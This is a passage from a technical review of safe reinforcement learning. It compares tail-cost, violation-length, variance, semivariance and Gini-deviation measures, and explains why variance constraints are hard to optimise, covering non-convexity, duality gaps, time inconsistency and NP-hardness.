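| Walker2d | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. For Walker2d it was tail-safe on four of five seeds, and the fifth had a tail cost of 28.3. SAC with a multiplier, which limits only the average cost, was tail-safe on every seed for Ant and Walker2d.

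The tail estimate was unnecessary on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming removed it, HalfCheetah and Hopper. When they penalised the average of all 16 quantiles instead of the highest four, the policies were still tail-safe on every seed, and the return on Hopper rose to 1,246. They also trained SAC with a multiplier to a stricter average limit than the one used in testing. With a limit of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, the tail cost was 0 on both tasks, and the returns were 1,693 and 1,000. These SAC results come from one seed each, but they agree with the inequality at the start of this section, in which a low enough average cost limits how high the tail cost can be.

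### Episodes that are both safe and rewarding

Tetteh and Fleming argue that training can control the tail of the cost distribution when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both within budget and high in return. In 200 further test episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget every time on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of the time on Walker2d, with median returns above 2,900 in those episodes. On PointGoal2, the within-budget episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some within-budget episodes had a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total.

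Part of this explanation is true by definition. If ten or more of 100 episodes exceed the budget, the ten worst all exceed it, and so does the tail cost. A tail-safe policy must therefore keep at least 91 episodes within budget. Those episodes also earned a high return in locomotion, which is informative because it doesn't follow from the definition.

Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, training OQ-SAC once for each number.

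| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

Even the policy trained with one hazard had an unsafe tail, although it did its task well and almost certainly kept its average cost within budget. Its ten worst episodes add only 4.1 to the mean, so the mean could exceed 25 only if the other 90 episodes, all within budget, cost more than 23 each on average. With two hazards, only six episodes went over budget, but they must have cost at least 177 each on average to produce that policy's tail. With eight hazards, the safe episodes earned slightly more reward than the rest, so safety and reward did not conflict in them, perhaps because their layouts happened to leave a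 clear path.

This evidence has large gaps. At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, but none did on any navigation task, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the pattern of costs from that of other differences between the two kinds of task. Most results rest on three seeds, and each tail estimate rests on ten episodes. Training was short, at one million steps.

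Two other groups had more success on PointGoal1. McCarthy and colleagues trained for five million steps on an altered version with 400-step episodes and a budget of 10, which allows the same 2.5% of costly steps. Over ten seeds, ORAC reached a return of 32.8 with an average cost of 10.0 in the worst quarter of episodes. SAC with a multiplier had a return of 35.1 and a worst-quarter cost of 31.0, so ORAC reduced that cost by about two thirds and gave up little reward. The average cost would be higher in the worst tenth of episodes than in the worst quarter, so these policies might still fail Tetteh and Fleming's test.

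*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained for ten million steps with a cost budget of 25. Its method stops optimizing reward whenever the distribution of recent episode costs moves too far from a safe reference. Late in training, it kept 98.7% of PointGoal1 episodes within budget, compared with 25.8% for CPO, but its return in those episodes was 9.8, compared with 19.2 for CPO. Short training or the choice of methods may therefore explain some of the failure that Tetteh and Fleming found, but both their results and SteinGate's show a large loss of reward.

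### How often and by how much

Researchers seldom publish enough data to check the tail of a policy's cost distribution. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) follows a common protocol. It sets a cost budget of 25, runs 20 test episodes at each evaluation, and reports late-training results as a mean and standard deviation over training runs. That standard deviation does not measure the spread across episodes. If three runs all produced the earlier example policy, with ten costly episodes in every hundred, the standard deviation would be 0 over runs and 30 over episodes. Twenty episodes is also a small sample. If each episode has a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, a 20-episode test will include no disasters more than a third of the time.

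A guarantee that holds "with high probability" can also mislead. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy chosen during training has an expected cost within budget. Even when this holds, single episodes may exceed the budget.

In *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026), 18 of 175 trained policies met the budget on average but exceeded it in tail cost. Most combinations of method and task had no such policies. The count does not apply directly to ordinary hazards, because the paper used an artificial cost with occasional spikes. It also used only 20 test episodes per policy, so the tail cost, which covers the worst 5% of episodes, is the cost of the single worst episode.

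Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, report the violation probability and the *excess cost*, which counts only the part of each episode's cost above the budget. The two are related by

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,C-d)]=\mathbb{P}(C>d)\;\mathbb{E}[C-d\mid C>d].$$

One study of policies that adapt to a new task from experience, without further training, compares Safe AD with A-Lag, which adds a multiplier that changes between test episodes. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had the lower mean cost but went over budget more often, in 15.8% of episodes against 12.3%. When they went over, A-Lag exceeded the budget by about 13 and Safe AD by about 20. On Ant, A-Lag went over budget about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much, so both had an excess cost of about 2.2. The violation probability alone would favour A-Lag on Ant, and the excess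 cost alone would show no difference.

### Long violations and short ones

All of these measures start from an episode's total cost, so they ignore when the costs occurred. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that separates long violations from short ones, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode $\tau$, let $m(\tau)$ be the longest unbroken run of costly steps and $T(\tau)$ the length of the episode. Then

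$$\mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m(\tau)}{T(\tau)}\Big],$$

where $D$ is a batch of episodes collected during training. In a 1,000-step episode, twelve crossings of a hazard at three steps each give a ratio of 0.003, while a single stay of 36 steps gives 0.036. Eckel and colleagues illustrate the point with two paths around a forbidden circle that have similar total costs, although the longest violation lasts eight steps on one and three on the other. They consider the path with short violations safer, and also more useful for learning where the boundary lies.

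They then trained several algorithms on a small task with such a circle and 50-step episodes. In the hardest version, CPO and Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), an algorithm that limits tail cost, both had a cost rate of 0.11 over training. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, equivalent to violations lasting 10 and 25 consecutive steps. WCSAC's finished policy had the lower average cost, though, at 0.01, while CPO's was 8.28, over the limit of 5.

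A low EMCC can also come from a policy that ignores the constraint. TRPO with a multiplier had an EMCC of 0.19 in the same period, slightly below CPO's, because it crossed the forbidden circle by the shortest path, which kept its violations brief. Its finished policy still had an average cost of 9, so EMCC has to be reported together with total cost.

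## Which variance is limited, and what does it count as risk?

A policy can stay within budget on average but have a few episodes with very high cost. Its cost then has a high variance from episode to episode, and a variance limit may exclude it, depending on which variance is limited. Researchers use "variance" for the spread of episode totals, the spread of single steps, and two different properties of a process that never ends. A policy can have a large variance in one of these senses and none in another.

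### The same step variance, four different episodes

Take an episode of two steps, each with a cost of 0 or 10.

| How the costs arise | Possible episode costs | Step variance | Episode variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0, then 10 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| One coin toss decides which step costs 10 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| A separate coin toss for each step | 0, 10 or 20 | 25 | 50 |
| One coin toss sets both steps to 0 or both to 10 | 0 or 20 | 25 | 100 |

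In every row, half of all steps cost 10, so the pooled mean is 5 and every step lies 5 away from it. That makes the step variance 25 throughout. The episode variance is the sum of the two squared deviations, which is 50 in every row, plus twice the average product of the deviations. That product is always −25 when one step costs 0 and the other costs 10, averages 0 with separate tosses, and is always 25 when the steps match. So the whole difference between 0 and 100 comes from the correlation between steps, measured around their common mean. (In the first row nothing is random, and the negative product simply reflects the fixed schedule.)

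Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, introduced step variance as a measure of risk under the name "reward volatility". They acknowledge that it leaves out the correlations between rewards at different times, but propose it for cases where each step matters in itself. A trading desk, for instance, is accountable for its daily results, and a share price can move wildly during a day and still close where it opened. In their example, two deterministic loops repeat a pattern of gains and losses. One loop swings ten times as far as the other, so its step variance is a hundred times higher, but both have zero episode variance. If the loop with the larger swings has even a slightly higher mean return, an agent that weighs mean return against episode variance will always choose it.

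The same property can be a disadvantage of step variance. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze in which the safe path consists of ten moves with a reward of −1 each, followed by a reward for reaching the goal. Every episode on this path is identical, yet the step variance is 10 when the goal is worth 10 and about 36.4 when it is worth 20. Increasing the goal's reward therefore makes the safe path look riskier by this measure, even though the path is just as predictable.

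### How step variance bounds episode variance

Bisi and colleagues prove that a low step variance still guarantees a low episode variance. Let $\nu^2$ be the step variance, with a step at time $t$ weighted by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ so that the weights add up to 1. Then the variance of the discounted total is at most

$$\frac{\nu^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If $\bar c$ is the weighted mean cost per step, the total differs from its mean by $\sum_t\gamma^t(c_t-\bar c)$. By the inequality, the square of this sum is at most $\sum_t\gamma^t = 1/(1-\gamma)$ times $\sum_t\gamma^t(c_t-\bar c)^2$. The expectation of this last sum is $\nu^2/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying it by $1/(1-\gamma)$ gives the bound.

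For $T$ undiscounted steps, the same argument gives a factor of $T^2$. In the two-step example, the upper bound is $4\times 25=100$, and the policy with matching steps reaches it. In the earlier example, with 1,000-step episodes and a step variance of 0.0099, the upper bound is 9,900, while the true episode variance is 900. Step variance gives no positive lower bound, since the episode variance can be zero for any step variance.

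Step variance provides almost no information beyond the average cost when each step costs either 0 or 1, as in most of the benchmark tasks. If a share $p$ of all steps is costly, the average cost is $p$ and the step variance is $p(1-p)$, which depends only on that average. A budget of 25 costly steps in 1,000 corresponds to a step variance of about 0.0244. Limiting the step variance to that figure would allow every policy the budget allows, plus those that make at least 97.5% of steps costly.

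### Sobel's recursion for episode variance

Episode variance has to account for the correlation between steps, and there is an exact way to do so one step at a time. Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, gave formulae for the variance and higher moments of a discounted total under a fixed policy. Let $V_c(s)$ be the expected cost from state $s$ onwards, as before, and let $W(s)$ be the variance of that cost. Then

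$$W(s)=\operatorname{Var}\big(c+\gamma V_c(s')\mid s\big)+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[W(s')\mid s\big].$$

The first term measures how much the next step can change the expected total cost, through its own cost $c$ and the state $s'$ it leads to. The second term is the uncertainty that remains after that step. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$.

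For the earlier robot at the gap between two hazards, the expected cost is 2 if it gets through cleanly (probability 0.8) and 5 if it drifts (probability 0.2). Without discounting, the variance of this expected cost is $0.8\times 0.2\times 3^2=1.44$. If the cost of the rest of the route has a variance of 4, the total cost from the gap onwards has a variance of 5.44.

The correlation between steps affects the variance through $V_c(s')$. When one coin toss sets both steps, the toss changes the expected total from 10 to either 0 or 20, so the first term is 100 and no uncertainty remains. When each step has its own toss, the two tosses contribute 25 each.

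In *Learning with Safety Constraints*, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) limit expected cost, not variance. They define a "local variance", the variance of the next state's value, separately for the reward and for each cost, and use it to calculate how many samples an agent must collect to learn a constrained task.

The recursion evaluates a given policy. Sobel's paper also discusses the obstacles to using the formula in an algorithm that searches for a good policy.

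### Processes that never end

Some systems, such as a power plant or a warehouse, have no natural episodes. Researchers then consider the average reward per step over an unlimited time, which depends on how often the system is in each state in the long run. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Deep RL*, maximise this average, $\rho$, subject to a limit on

$$\Lambda=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(r_t-\rho)^2\Big].$$

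They call $\Lambda$ the long-run variance, but it is a step variance, because it averages the squared deviations of single steps and contains no products of different steps. Kawai and Katoh (1987), in *Variance Constrained Markov Decision Process*, had already limited the steady-state variance of the reward per transition and applied this to replacing machinery as it deteriorates. They found that an optimal policy mixes at most two non-random policies. *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* (1989) replaced the limit with a penalty on variability in the stream of rewards, and formulated the problem as a nonlinear program over visitation frequencies.

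"Long-run variance" could also mean the rate at which the variance of the running total grows. Van Dijk and Sladký (2006) show in *On the Total Reward Variance for Continuous-Time Markov Reward Chains* that this growth is eventually linear, and explain how to compute its rate. Unlike $\Lambda$, this rate includes the correlation between steps. If each two-step pattern in the table repeats forever, with new tosses for each pair, $\Lambda$ is 25 for all four patterns, but the variance of the total grows by 0, 0, 25 and 50 per step.

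Even the variability of single steps has more than one long-run definition. Baykal-Gursoy and Ross (1992) distinguish the "expected time-average variability" from the "time-average expected variability" and note that the two generally differ. For example, suppose a machine settles at random on its first day into costing either 0 or 10 every day, with equal probability. The cost doesn't vary around each run's own average, but its variance around the average of all runs is 25. A limit on the variability within runs would therefore be met even though half of the machines are bad.

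### Variance of reward and variance of cost

Each of these definitions applies to both rewards and costs. Limiting the variance of reward is meant to make performance reliable, and limiting the variance of cost is meant to do the same for safety. Most work on variance concerns the reward. For example, Zhong and colleagues limit the variance of the same reward that the agent maximises. One of their motivating examples is a robot that cares for elderly people, where a small change in operation could be devastating. But a limit on reward variance can account for such harm only if the harm changes the reward.

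In the earlier example of 100 episodes, the variance of the return is only 16, although the variance of the cost is 900. Merging the two signals can make matters worse. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each unit of cost. The ten harmful episodes, with a return of 30 and a cost of 100, now have a net return of 20, the same as the eighty ordinary ones. The variance of the net return is only 9, and all of it comes from the ten episodes that earned 30 without causing harm. An agent could reduce this variance by earning less in those ten episodes, which are its best.

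### What variance leaves out, and what it punishes

A policy that costs 100 in every episode has an episode variance of zero. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists, among the defining properties of any measure of variability, that it is zero when the outcome is constant and does not change when a constant is added to every outcome. A limit on variance alone therefore does not limit harm, and can even favour a more harmful policy. If episodes cost 100 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, the variance is $10{,}000\,p(1-p)$, which is 900 when one episode in ten is costly and 475 when nineteen in twenty are.

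Limiting the expected cost to 25 as well would rule out both the policy that always costs 100 and the one that costs 100 in nineteen episodes out of twenty. But variance still treats unusually good episodes as risk. For example, a policy that always costs 25 has a variance of 0, while one that costs 25 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest has a variance of 56.25. The second policy is never worse and sometimes better, but a variance limit of 50 would exclude it.

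Variance also depends on the scale of the numbers, because doubling every outcome quadruples it. This matters when the designer subtracts a penalty $\lambda\operatorname{Var}$ from the mean instead of setting a limit. Suppose policy A has a mean return of 10 and a variance of 4, while policy B has a mean of 12 and a variance of 16. With $\lambda=0.1$, B scores higher, by 10.4 to 9.6. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, A scores higher, by 60 to −40. Luo and colleagues warn in both papers that rescaling the reward can change the optimal policy. A designer who knows the scaling factor can easily correct for it. In this example, dividing $\lambda$ by ten restores the original ranking, and a hard limit on variance stays equivalent if its threshold is multiplied by a hundred.

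### Semivariance

Semivariance counts only the deviations on the bad side of the mean. For costs, that is the upper side:

$$\operatorname{SV}(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\mathbb{E}[C])^2\;\mathbf{1}\{C\ge\mathbb{E}[C]\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For returns, the inequality points the other way. Some authors instead average only over the bad episodes, which changes the scale considerably. For the policy with ten costly episodes in a hundred, the formula above gives 810, and the average over bad episodes alone gives 8,100.

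Semivariance reduces the penalty on good episodes but does not remove it. In the policy that costs 25 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, the zero-cost episodes lower the mean to 22.5, so the episodes that cost 25 lie above it. This policy's semivariance is about 5.6, compared with 0 for the policy that always costs 25. Measuring only deviations above the fixed budget of 25 would give 0 for both policies.

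Adding the mean also helps. Luo and colleagues credit Tamar and co-authors with the result that the mean plus the semideviation (the square root of semivariance) is a *coherent* risk measure. Coherence implies that if one policy is no worse than another in every outcome, it cannot get a worse score. The policy with some zero-cost episodes scores $22.5+2.4=24.9$, slightly better than the 25 of the policy without them. A policy that always costs 100 scores 100, so a limit on this sum restricts the level of harm. A limit on semivariance alone does not, because semivariance is zero for any constant cost.

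### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues proposed in 2023 to replace variance with Gini deviation, which the statistician Corrado Gini described in 1912. If $X$ and $X'$ are the outcomes of two independent episodes under the same policy, then

$$\operatorname{GD}(X)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|X-X'|,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(X)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,(X-X')^2 .$$

For the policy with ten costly episodes in a hundred, two randomly chosen episodes have different costs with probability 0.18, and the difference is always 100. The Gini deviation is half the expected difference, or 9, while the variance is 900. The Gini deviation is in the same units as the cost, so doubling the costs doubles it to 18, whereas the variance quadruples to 3,600.

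The mean cost plus the Gini deviation, $\mathbb{E}[C]+\operatorname{GD}(C)$, is the expected cost of the worse of two episodes, because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference. Here it is $10+9=19$. For returns, the mean minus the Gini deviation is likewise the expected return of the worse of two episodes. This is a sensible measure of caution. But if the weight on the Gini deviation exceeds 1, lowering the best returns can improve the score, and Luo and colleagues used a weight of 1.2 in their maze.

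On its own, Gini deviation shares two faults with variance. It is zero for a policy whose cost is 100 in every episode, and it treats good and bad deviations alike, so it is 9 whether the cost is 100 in a tenth of episodes or in nine tenths, and zero in the rest. Gini deviation is also far less sensitive than variance to rare disasters. If the cost is 10,000 in one episode out of a thousand and zero in the rest, the variance is 99,900, but the Gini deviation is about 10, barely higher than in the previous example.

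Both papers by Luo and colleagues incorrectly state that variance is always at least $\sqrt3$ times the Gini deviation. For a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083, while $\sqrt3$ times the Gini deviation of 1/6 is about 0.289. The inequality does hold for the standard deviation.

### Experiments with the alternatives

In the maze, the first of the 2023 experiments, every move earned −1 except a move into one square, which earned −15, −1 or 13 at random, with a mean of −1. The short path to the goal went through that square, and a slightly longer one avoided it. With a goal reward of 20, an agent that penalised episode variance learned the safe path. With a goal reward of 40, it and two other methods based on episode variance performed worse, while the Gini method continued to work. The larger goal reward adds the same amount to every successful episode,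 so it does not change the variance of the safe path, but it enlarges the squared returns that the episode-variance methods use to estimate the effect of a change in policy.

Mean-Variance Policy Iteration, a method based on step variance, also found the safe path when the goal reward was 20 and failed when it was 40. The method alters the rewards, and early in training it turned the goal reward of 40 into about −281. The agent lost only about 95 by wandering until the episode ended, so it did better by avoiding the goal.

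Luo and colleagues also tested a simulated lunar lander that received a large random reward for landing on the right. None of the variance methods learned to land properly. The Gini method earned about as much as an agent without a penalty and landed on the left more often. The methods differed less in three robot simulations with a noisy region, where Mean-Variance Policy Iteration also learned to be cautious.

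The 2025 paper is the main later assessment, but it has the same lead author, so it is not independent. It compares nine measures of variability, describes the earlier estimate of the Gini gradient as biased, and offers an unbiased one. In a maze with four kinds of random reward, agents that penalised variance or semivariance learned unstably and did not find the cautious path. Agents that used the other seven measures found it, although some did so less reliably. On the lunar lander, agents that used Gini deviation, semideviation, mean absolute deviation or CVaR deviation (the gap between the mean and the average of the worst outcomes) landed on the left more than 80% of the time. Agents that used standard deviation did so less than 60% of the time.

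These results are better evidence about training than about which measure best describes risk. A limit of 900 on variance permits the same policies as a limit of 30 on standard deviation, and semivariance and semideviation are related in the same way. Yet semideviation did well where semivariance failed, and standard deviation did better than variance. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the square root, which rescales the gradient and steadies the updates. In all the experiments, the researchers created the risk by adding noise to the reward, and penalised the spread of returns. None tested a limit on the variance or Gini deviation of a separate safety cost.

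## Why is a variance limit harder to optimise than an expected-cost limit?

Variance is awkward to limit even in a task with a single decision. Suppose that the agent chooses once between an action that costs 0 and an action that costs 10, and let $p$ be the probability that it takes the costly one. The expected cost is $10p$, and the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(C)=100p-(10p)^2=100\,p(1-p).$$

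Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 10 with probability $p$ in each episode, and no cost otherwise. An expected-cost limit of 2 allows every $p$ from 0 to 0.2. A variance limit of 16 allows those values and also every $p$ from 0.8 to 1, because a policy that nearly always incurs the cost is about as predictable as one that hardly ever does. The allowed values therefore form two separate intervals. If the designer tosses a coin before each episode to choose between a policy with $p=0.2$ and one with $p=0.8$, the mixture has $p=0.5$ and a variance of 25, which exceeds the limit even though both policies satisfy it.

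Linear programming requires the set of allowed solutions to be *convex*, meaning that every mixture of two allowed solutions is also allowed. If a better solution exists anywhere in the set, a small step towards it stays within the limits and raises the reward, so a solver cannot get stuck. Suppose the costly action earns a reward of 10 and the other earns nothing. Under the variance limit, a solver that starts at $p=0.1$ and improves in small steps stops at $p=0.2$ with a reward of 2. It cannot cross the gap to $p=1$, which earns 10 with zero variance.

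Here one could solve a separate linear program for each piece, but the number of pieces can grow with the task. Three actions with costs of 0, 10 and 20 already give three pieces under the same limit.

### Why a multiplier can miss the optimum

The multiplier can fail even when the allowed set is in one piece. Suppose that the costly action is available in only half of all episodes, so $p$ cannot exceed 0.5. The variance limit of 16 now allows only $p$ from 0 to 0.2, and the best policy has $p=0.2$ and a reward of 2. With a price $\lambda$ on variance, the agent maximises

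$$L(p,\lambda)=10p-\lambda\big(100\,p(1-p)-16\big).$$

For any positive $\lambda$ this curve bends upwards in $p$, so its highest point is at one end. At $p=0$ it equals $16\lambda$, and at $p=0.5$ it equals $5-9\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 0.2, the agent takes the costly action whenever it can, and when $\lambda$ is above 0.2, it never takes it. No value of $\lambda$ makes $p=0.2$ the best choice. An algorithm that adjusts $\lambda$ would measure a variance of 25, raise $\lambda$ until the agent switched to $p=0$, measure a variance of 0, lower $\lambda$, and repeat the cycle.

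If the algorithm spends 64% of its time at $p=0.5$, the variance averages exactly 16 over the cycle and the reward averages 3.2, which is 1.2 above the true optimum of 2. This difference is the *duality gap*. But no single policy achieves both averages. A policy that mixes the two behaviours in those proportions has $p=0.32$ and a variance of 21.76, because the behaviour it uses also varies between episodes. With an expected-cost limit of 2, the same kind of cycle does no harm, because spending 40% of the time at $p=0.5$ averages out to $p=0.2$, which is the optimum.

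*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that expected-cost limits have no duality gap when the choice of policies is broad enough, and that this holds approximately for sufficiently flexible parametrised policies. Such proofs usually also need Slater's condition, which requires some policy to be strictly within the limit; *Double Duality* (2024) uses it to keep the multiplier from growing without bound. The example satisfies Slater's condition, since $p=0$ has zero variance, but it is not convex. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a limit on the highest cost during an episode can also have a duality gap despite Slater's condition.

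Zhong and colleagues prove that their method for limiting step variance converges to a globally optimal policy, but they assume that a *saddle point* exists, meaning a policy and a penalty weight that are each the best response to the other. The example has no saddle point, yet it fits their setting if the task never ends and a reward of 10 is available at each step with probability one half. Their guarantee therefore does not cover every variance-limited task.

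### A plan that looks wrong halfway through

Tasks with several decisions add another difficulty. Suppose that, with probability one half, an episode costs 10 whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a cost of 0 and a gamble that costs 8 or 12 with equal probability.

| Choice | Mean from the start | Variance from the start | Mean at the choice | Variance at the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
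| Certain 0 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble on 8 or 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 4 |

From the start, the gamble has the lower variance, because 8 and 12 are both close to the 10 that the other episodes cost. Once the agent has reached the choice, the certain 0 has the lower variance. A limit of 5 on the episode variance rules out the certain 0 and so forces the agent to gamble, although either result of the gamble costs more than 0. (A policy that chooses at random does little better, since it must still gamble about 94% of the time.)

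By Sobel's recursion, the variance from the start is the average variance remaining at the choice plus the variance of the expected cost between the two branches. These two parts are $0.5\times 4=2$ and 0 for the gamble, and 0 and 25 for the certain 0. The agent already knows which branch it is in when it chooses, so its calculation at that point leaves out the second part.

Planning backwards means solving the last decision first, then the one before it, and so on. It works for expected cost because the lowest expected cost from a later state is always part of the lowest expected cost overall. Minimising variance this way would mean choosing the certain 0 and ending with an overall variance of 25.

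Adding an expected-cost limit would not fix the problem in this example, because no policy would satisfy both limits if the expected-cost limit were below about 9.7. Semivariance has the same defect as variance, since it is 12.5 for the certain 0 and 1 for the gamble. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) describes the counterpart for rewards, in which a decision maker who has been unexpectedly lucky early on may deliberately seek losses to keep the variance small.

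Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*, call a plan *time-consistent* if, at any later time, the rest of the plan is still optimal for the problem that starts then. They compare three ways to deal with plans that are not time-consistent, using the example of an investor who repeatedly divides wealth between a safe bond and risky assets.

The investor can *pre-commit*, which means choosing the best plan at the start and following it even when it no longer looks best. In their model, this plan steers wealth towards a fixed target. If wealth overshoots the target, an investor following the plan bets against assets that should gain on average, much as Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn.

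Alternatively, the investor can treat each later decision as made by a different person and look for an *equilibrium*, a plan from which nobody wants to depart alone. Working backwards from the last period finds this plan, but judged from the start, the plan is worse than the pre-committed one. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz score plans by the variance minus twice the mean, so lower is better. In their example with one risky asset, their formulas imply that over ten periods the pre-committed plan scores 0.48 lower than holding only the bond, and the equilibrium plan scores 0.40 lower. Over fifty periods, the differences are 6.1 and 2.0.

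Their own proposal is to change the state from one investor's current wealth to the whole probability distribution of wealth at that time. In the cost example, the state at the choice would still include the fact that half of all episodes cost 10, so the planner would pick the gamble. Backward planning then works again, and for a known starting wealth it gives the same plan as pre-commitment. However, backward planning must now search over distributions instead of single states, and the proposal removes the inconsistency only by redefining the state. An agent at the choice still takes the gamble when it could have had a cost of 0.

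### What Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove

Mannor and Tsitsiklis study how much computation is needed to decide whether some policy has a total reward with mean at least $m$ and variance at most $v$. They assume that the transition probabilities are known and the episode has a fixed length. The answer depends on what the policy can use to choose an action.

| Information available to the policy | Difficulty, with or without random choices |
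|---|---|
| Time and current state | Strongly NP-hard |
| Time, current state and total reward so far | NP-hard |
| Entire history | NP-hard |

If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial in its size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A problem is strongly NP-hard if it remains NP-hard even when all the numbers in the instance are small.

The proof of NP-hardness uses a puzzle about dividing numbers into two groups with equal sums. To turn the puzzle into a cost problem, suppose that with probability one half an episode costs 15 and ends. Otherwise the agent passes five tolls of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and decides at each whether to pay. The variance is zero only if the paid tolls add up to exactly 15, as 6 and 9 do. The number of combinations grows from 32 with five tolls to more than $10^{15}$ with fifty. As in the gamble example, the agent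 has to match its total cost to that of a branch that did not occur.

When the tolls are small, an algorithm can keep track of the possible totals instead of the combinations. Fifty tolls below 10, for example, add up to at most 450. The algorithm has to track many more totals when the tolls are huge. For a policy that knows its running total, deciding whether zero variance is possible is therefore hard only when the numbers are large.

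A policy that knows only the time and current state cannot use this shortcut, because it doesn't know the running total of reward. In the second proof, several routes lead to the same state, some with a reward of 1 already collected and others with −1, and the agent must then cancel that reward. This is trivial if the agent knows the running total. Otherwise, it has to pick actions that suit all the routes at once, which is as hard as 3-satisfiability, a standard problem about making many logical conditions true together. An ordinary policy network that sees only the current state has no more information than such a policy.

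An agent that knows its running total can also follow better policies. In one of their examples, the agent can stop with a reward of 0, or play on and receive 0 or 1 with equal probability, after which it may choose a further 0 or 1. If the variance must be zero, an agent that knows its running total can always finish with 1, while one that doesn't has to stop at 0. If the policy can make random choices, knowing the rest of the history gives no further benefit.

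### What remains tractable

The useful trick is to limit two expectations instead of a variance. Let $W$ be the total reward. Once the running total is part of the state, both $\mathbb{E}[W]$ and $\mathbb{E}[W^2]$ are linear in the visitation frequencies. If the designer fixes the mean at exactly $m$, the variance limit becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[W^2]\le v+m^2,$$

which is an ordinary linear constraint. For whole-number rewards, Mannor and Tsitsiklis therefore solve this version exactly in *pseudopolynomial* time, which means time polynomial in the size of the problem and in the largest reward. The same holds for deciding whether any policy has zero variance.

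But designers usually want a mean of *at least* $m$, which makes the problem non-convex again. In the gamble example, a policy that gambles half the time has a mean cost of 7.5 and a mean squared cost of 76, both halfway between those of the two pure choices. Its variance is 19.75, well above the halfway value of 13.5.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis did not find an exact pseudopolynomial algorithm for this version, but they give an approximate one. It divides the possible means into narrow intervals and solves a linear program for each. With whole-number rewards between −1 and 1 per step and episodes of 1,000 steps, the construction in their proof needs about 600,000 linear programs to keep the error in the variance to at most 10. The number of programs is polynomial but inconveniently large. If the rewards are not whole numbers, they first round them down to a fine grid.

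They left open whether an exact pseudopolynomial algorithm exists, and even whether one can find the smallest possible variance when the mean does not matter. Finding the largest variance is easier because mixing policies then helps the planner.

The problem can be harder still without a fixed episode length. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (Piribauer, Sankur and Baier, 2022) considers an agent that collects non-negative amounts until it reaches a target, and scores each policy by its expected total minus a multiple of the variance. Deciding whether the best score exceeds a given number is EXPTIME-hard, so some instances require exponential time whether or not P = NP. The paper also gives a polynomial-time method for an easier problem, which is to find a policy with the least variance among those that achieve the highest possible expectation.

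In the benchmark tasks with costs of 0 or 1, a 1,000-step episode has only 1,001 possible totals, so a policy that sees its cost so far avoids the difficulty that large numbers caused with the tolls. The problem is still not convex, and it still has the enormous number of states that rules out linear programming even for expected-cost limits.

### The two-level method

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, split the problem into a search for one number and an ordinary planning task. They rely on a simple property of variance, which is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed target $y$:

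$$\operatorname{Var}(C)=\min_y\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-y)^2\big].$$

The best target is the mean itself. Xia and Yu work with rewards and penalise the variance instead of limiting it. For costs, with a penalty weight $\lambda$, their problem becomes

$$\min_y\;\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[C+\lambda(C-y)^2\big].$$

While $y$ is fixed, the inner problem contains only an expectation. The agent starts with $y$, subtracts each cost as the episode goes on, and at the end receives a penalty of $\lambda$ times the square of the remainder. Planning backwards works if the state includes this running remainder. The best policy can be deterministic, but it must depend on the costs so far.

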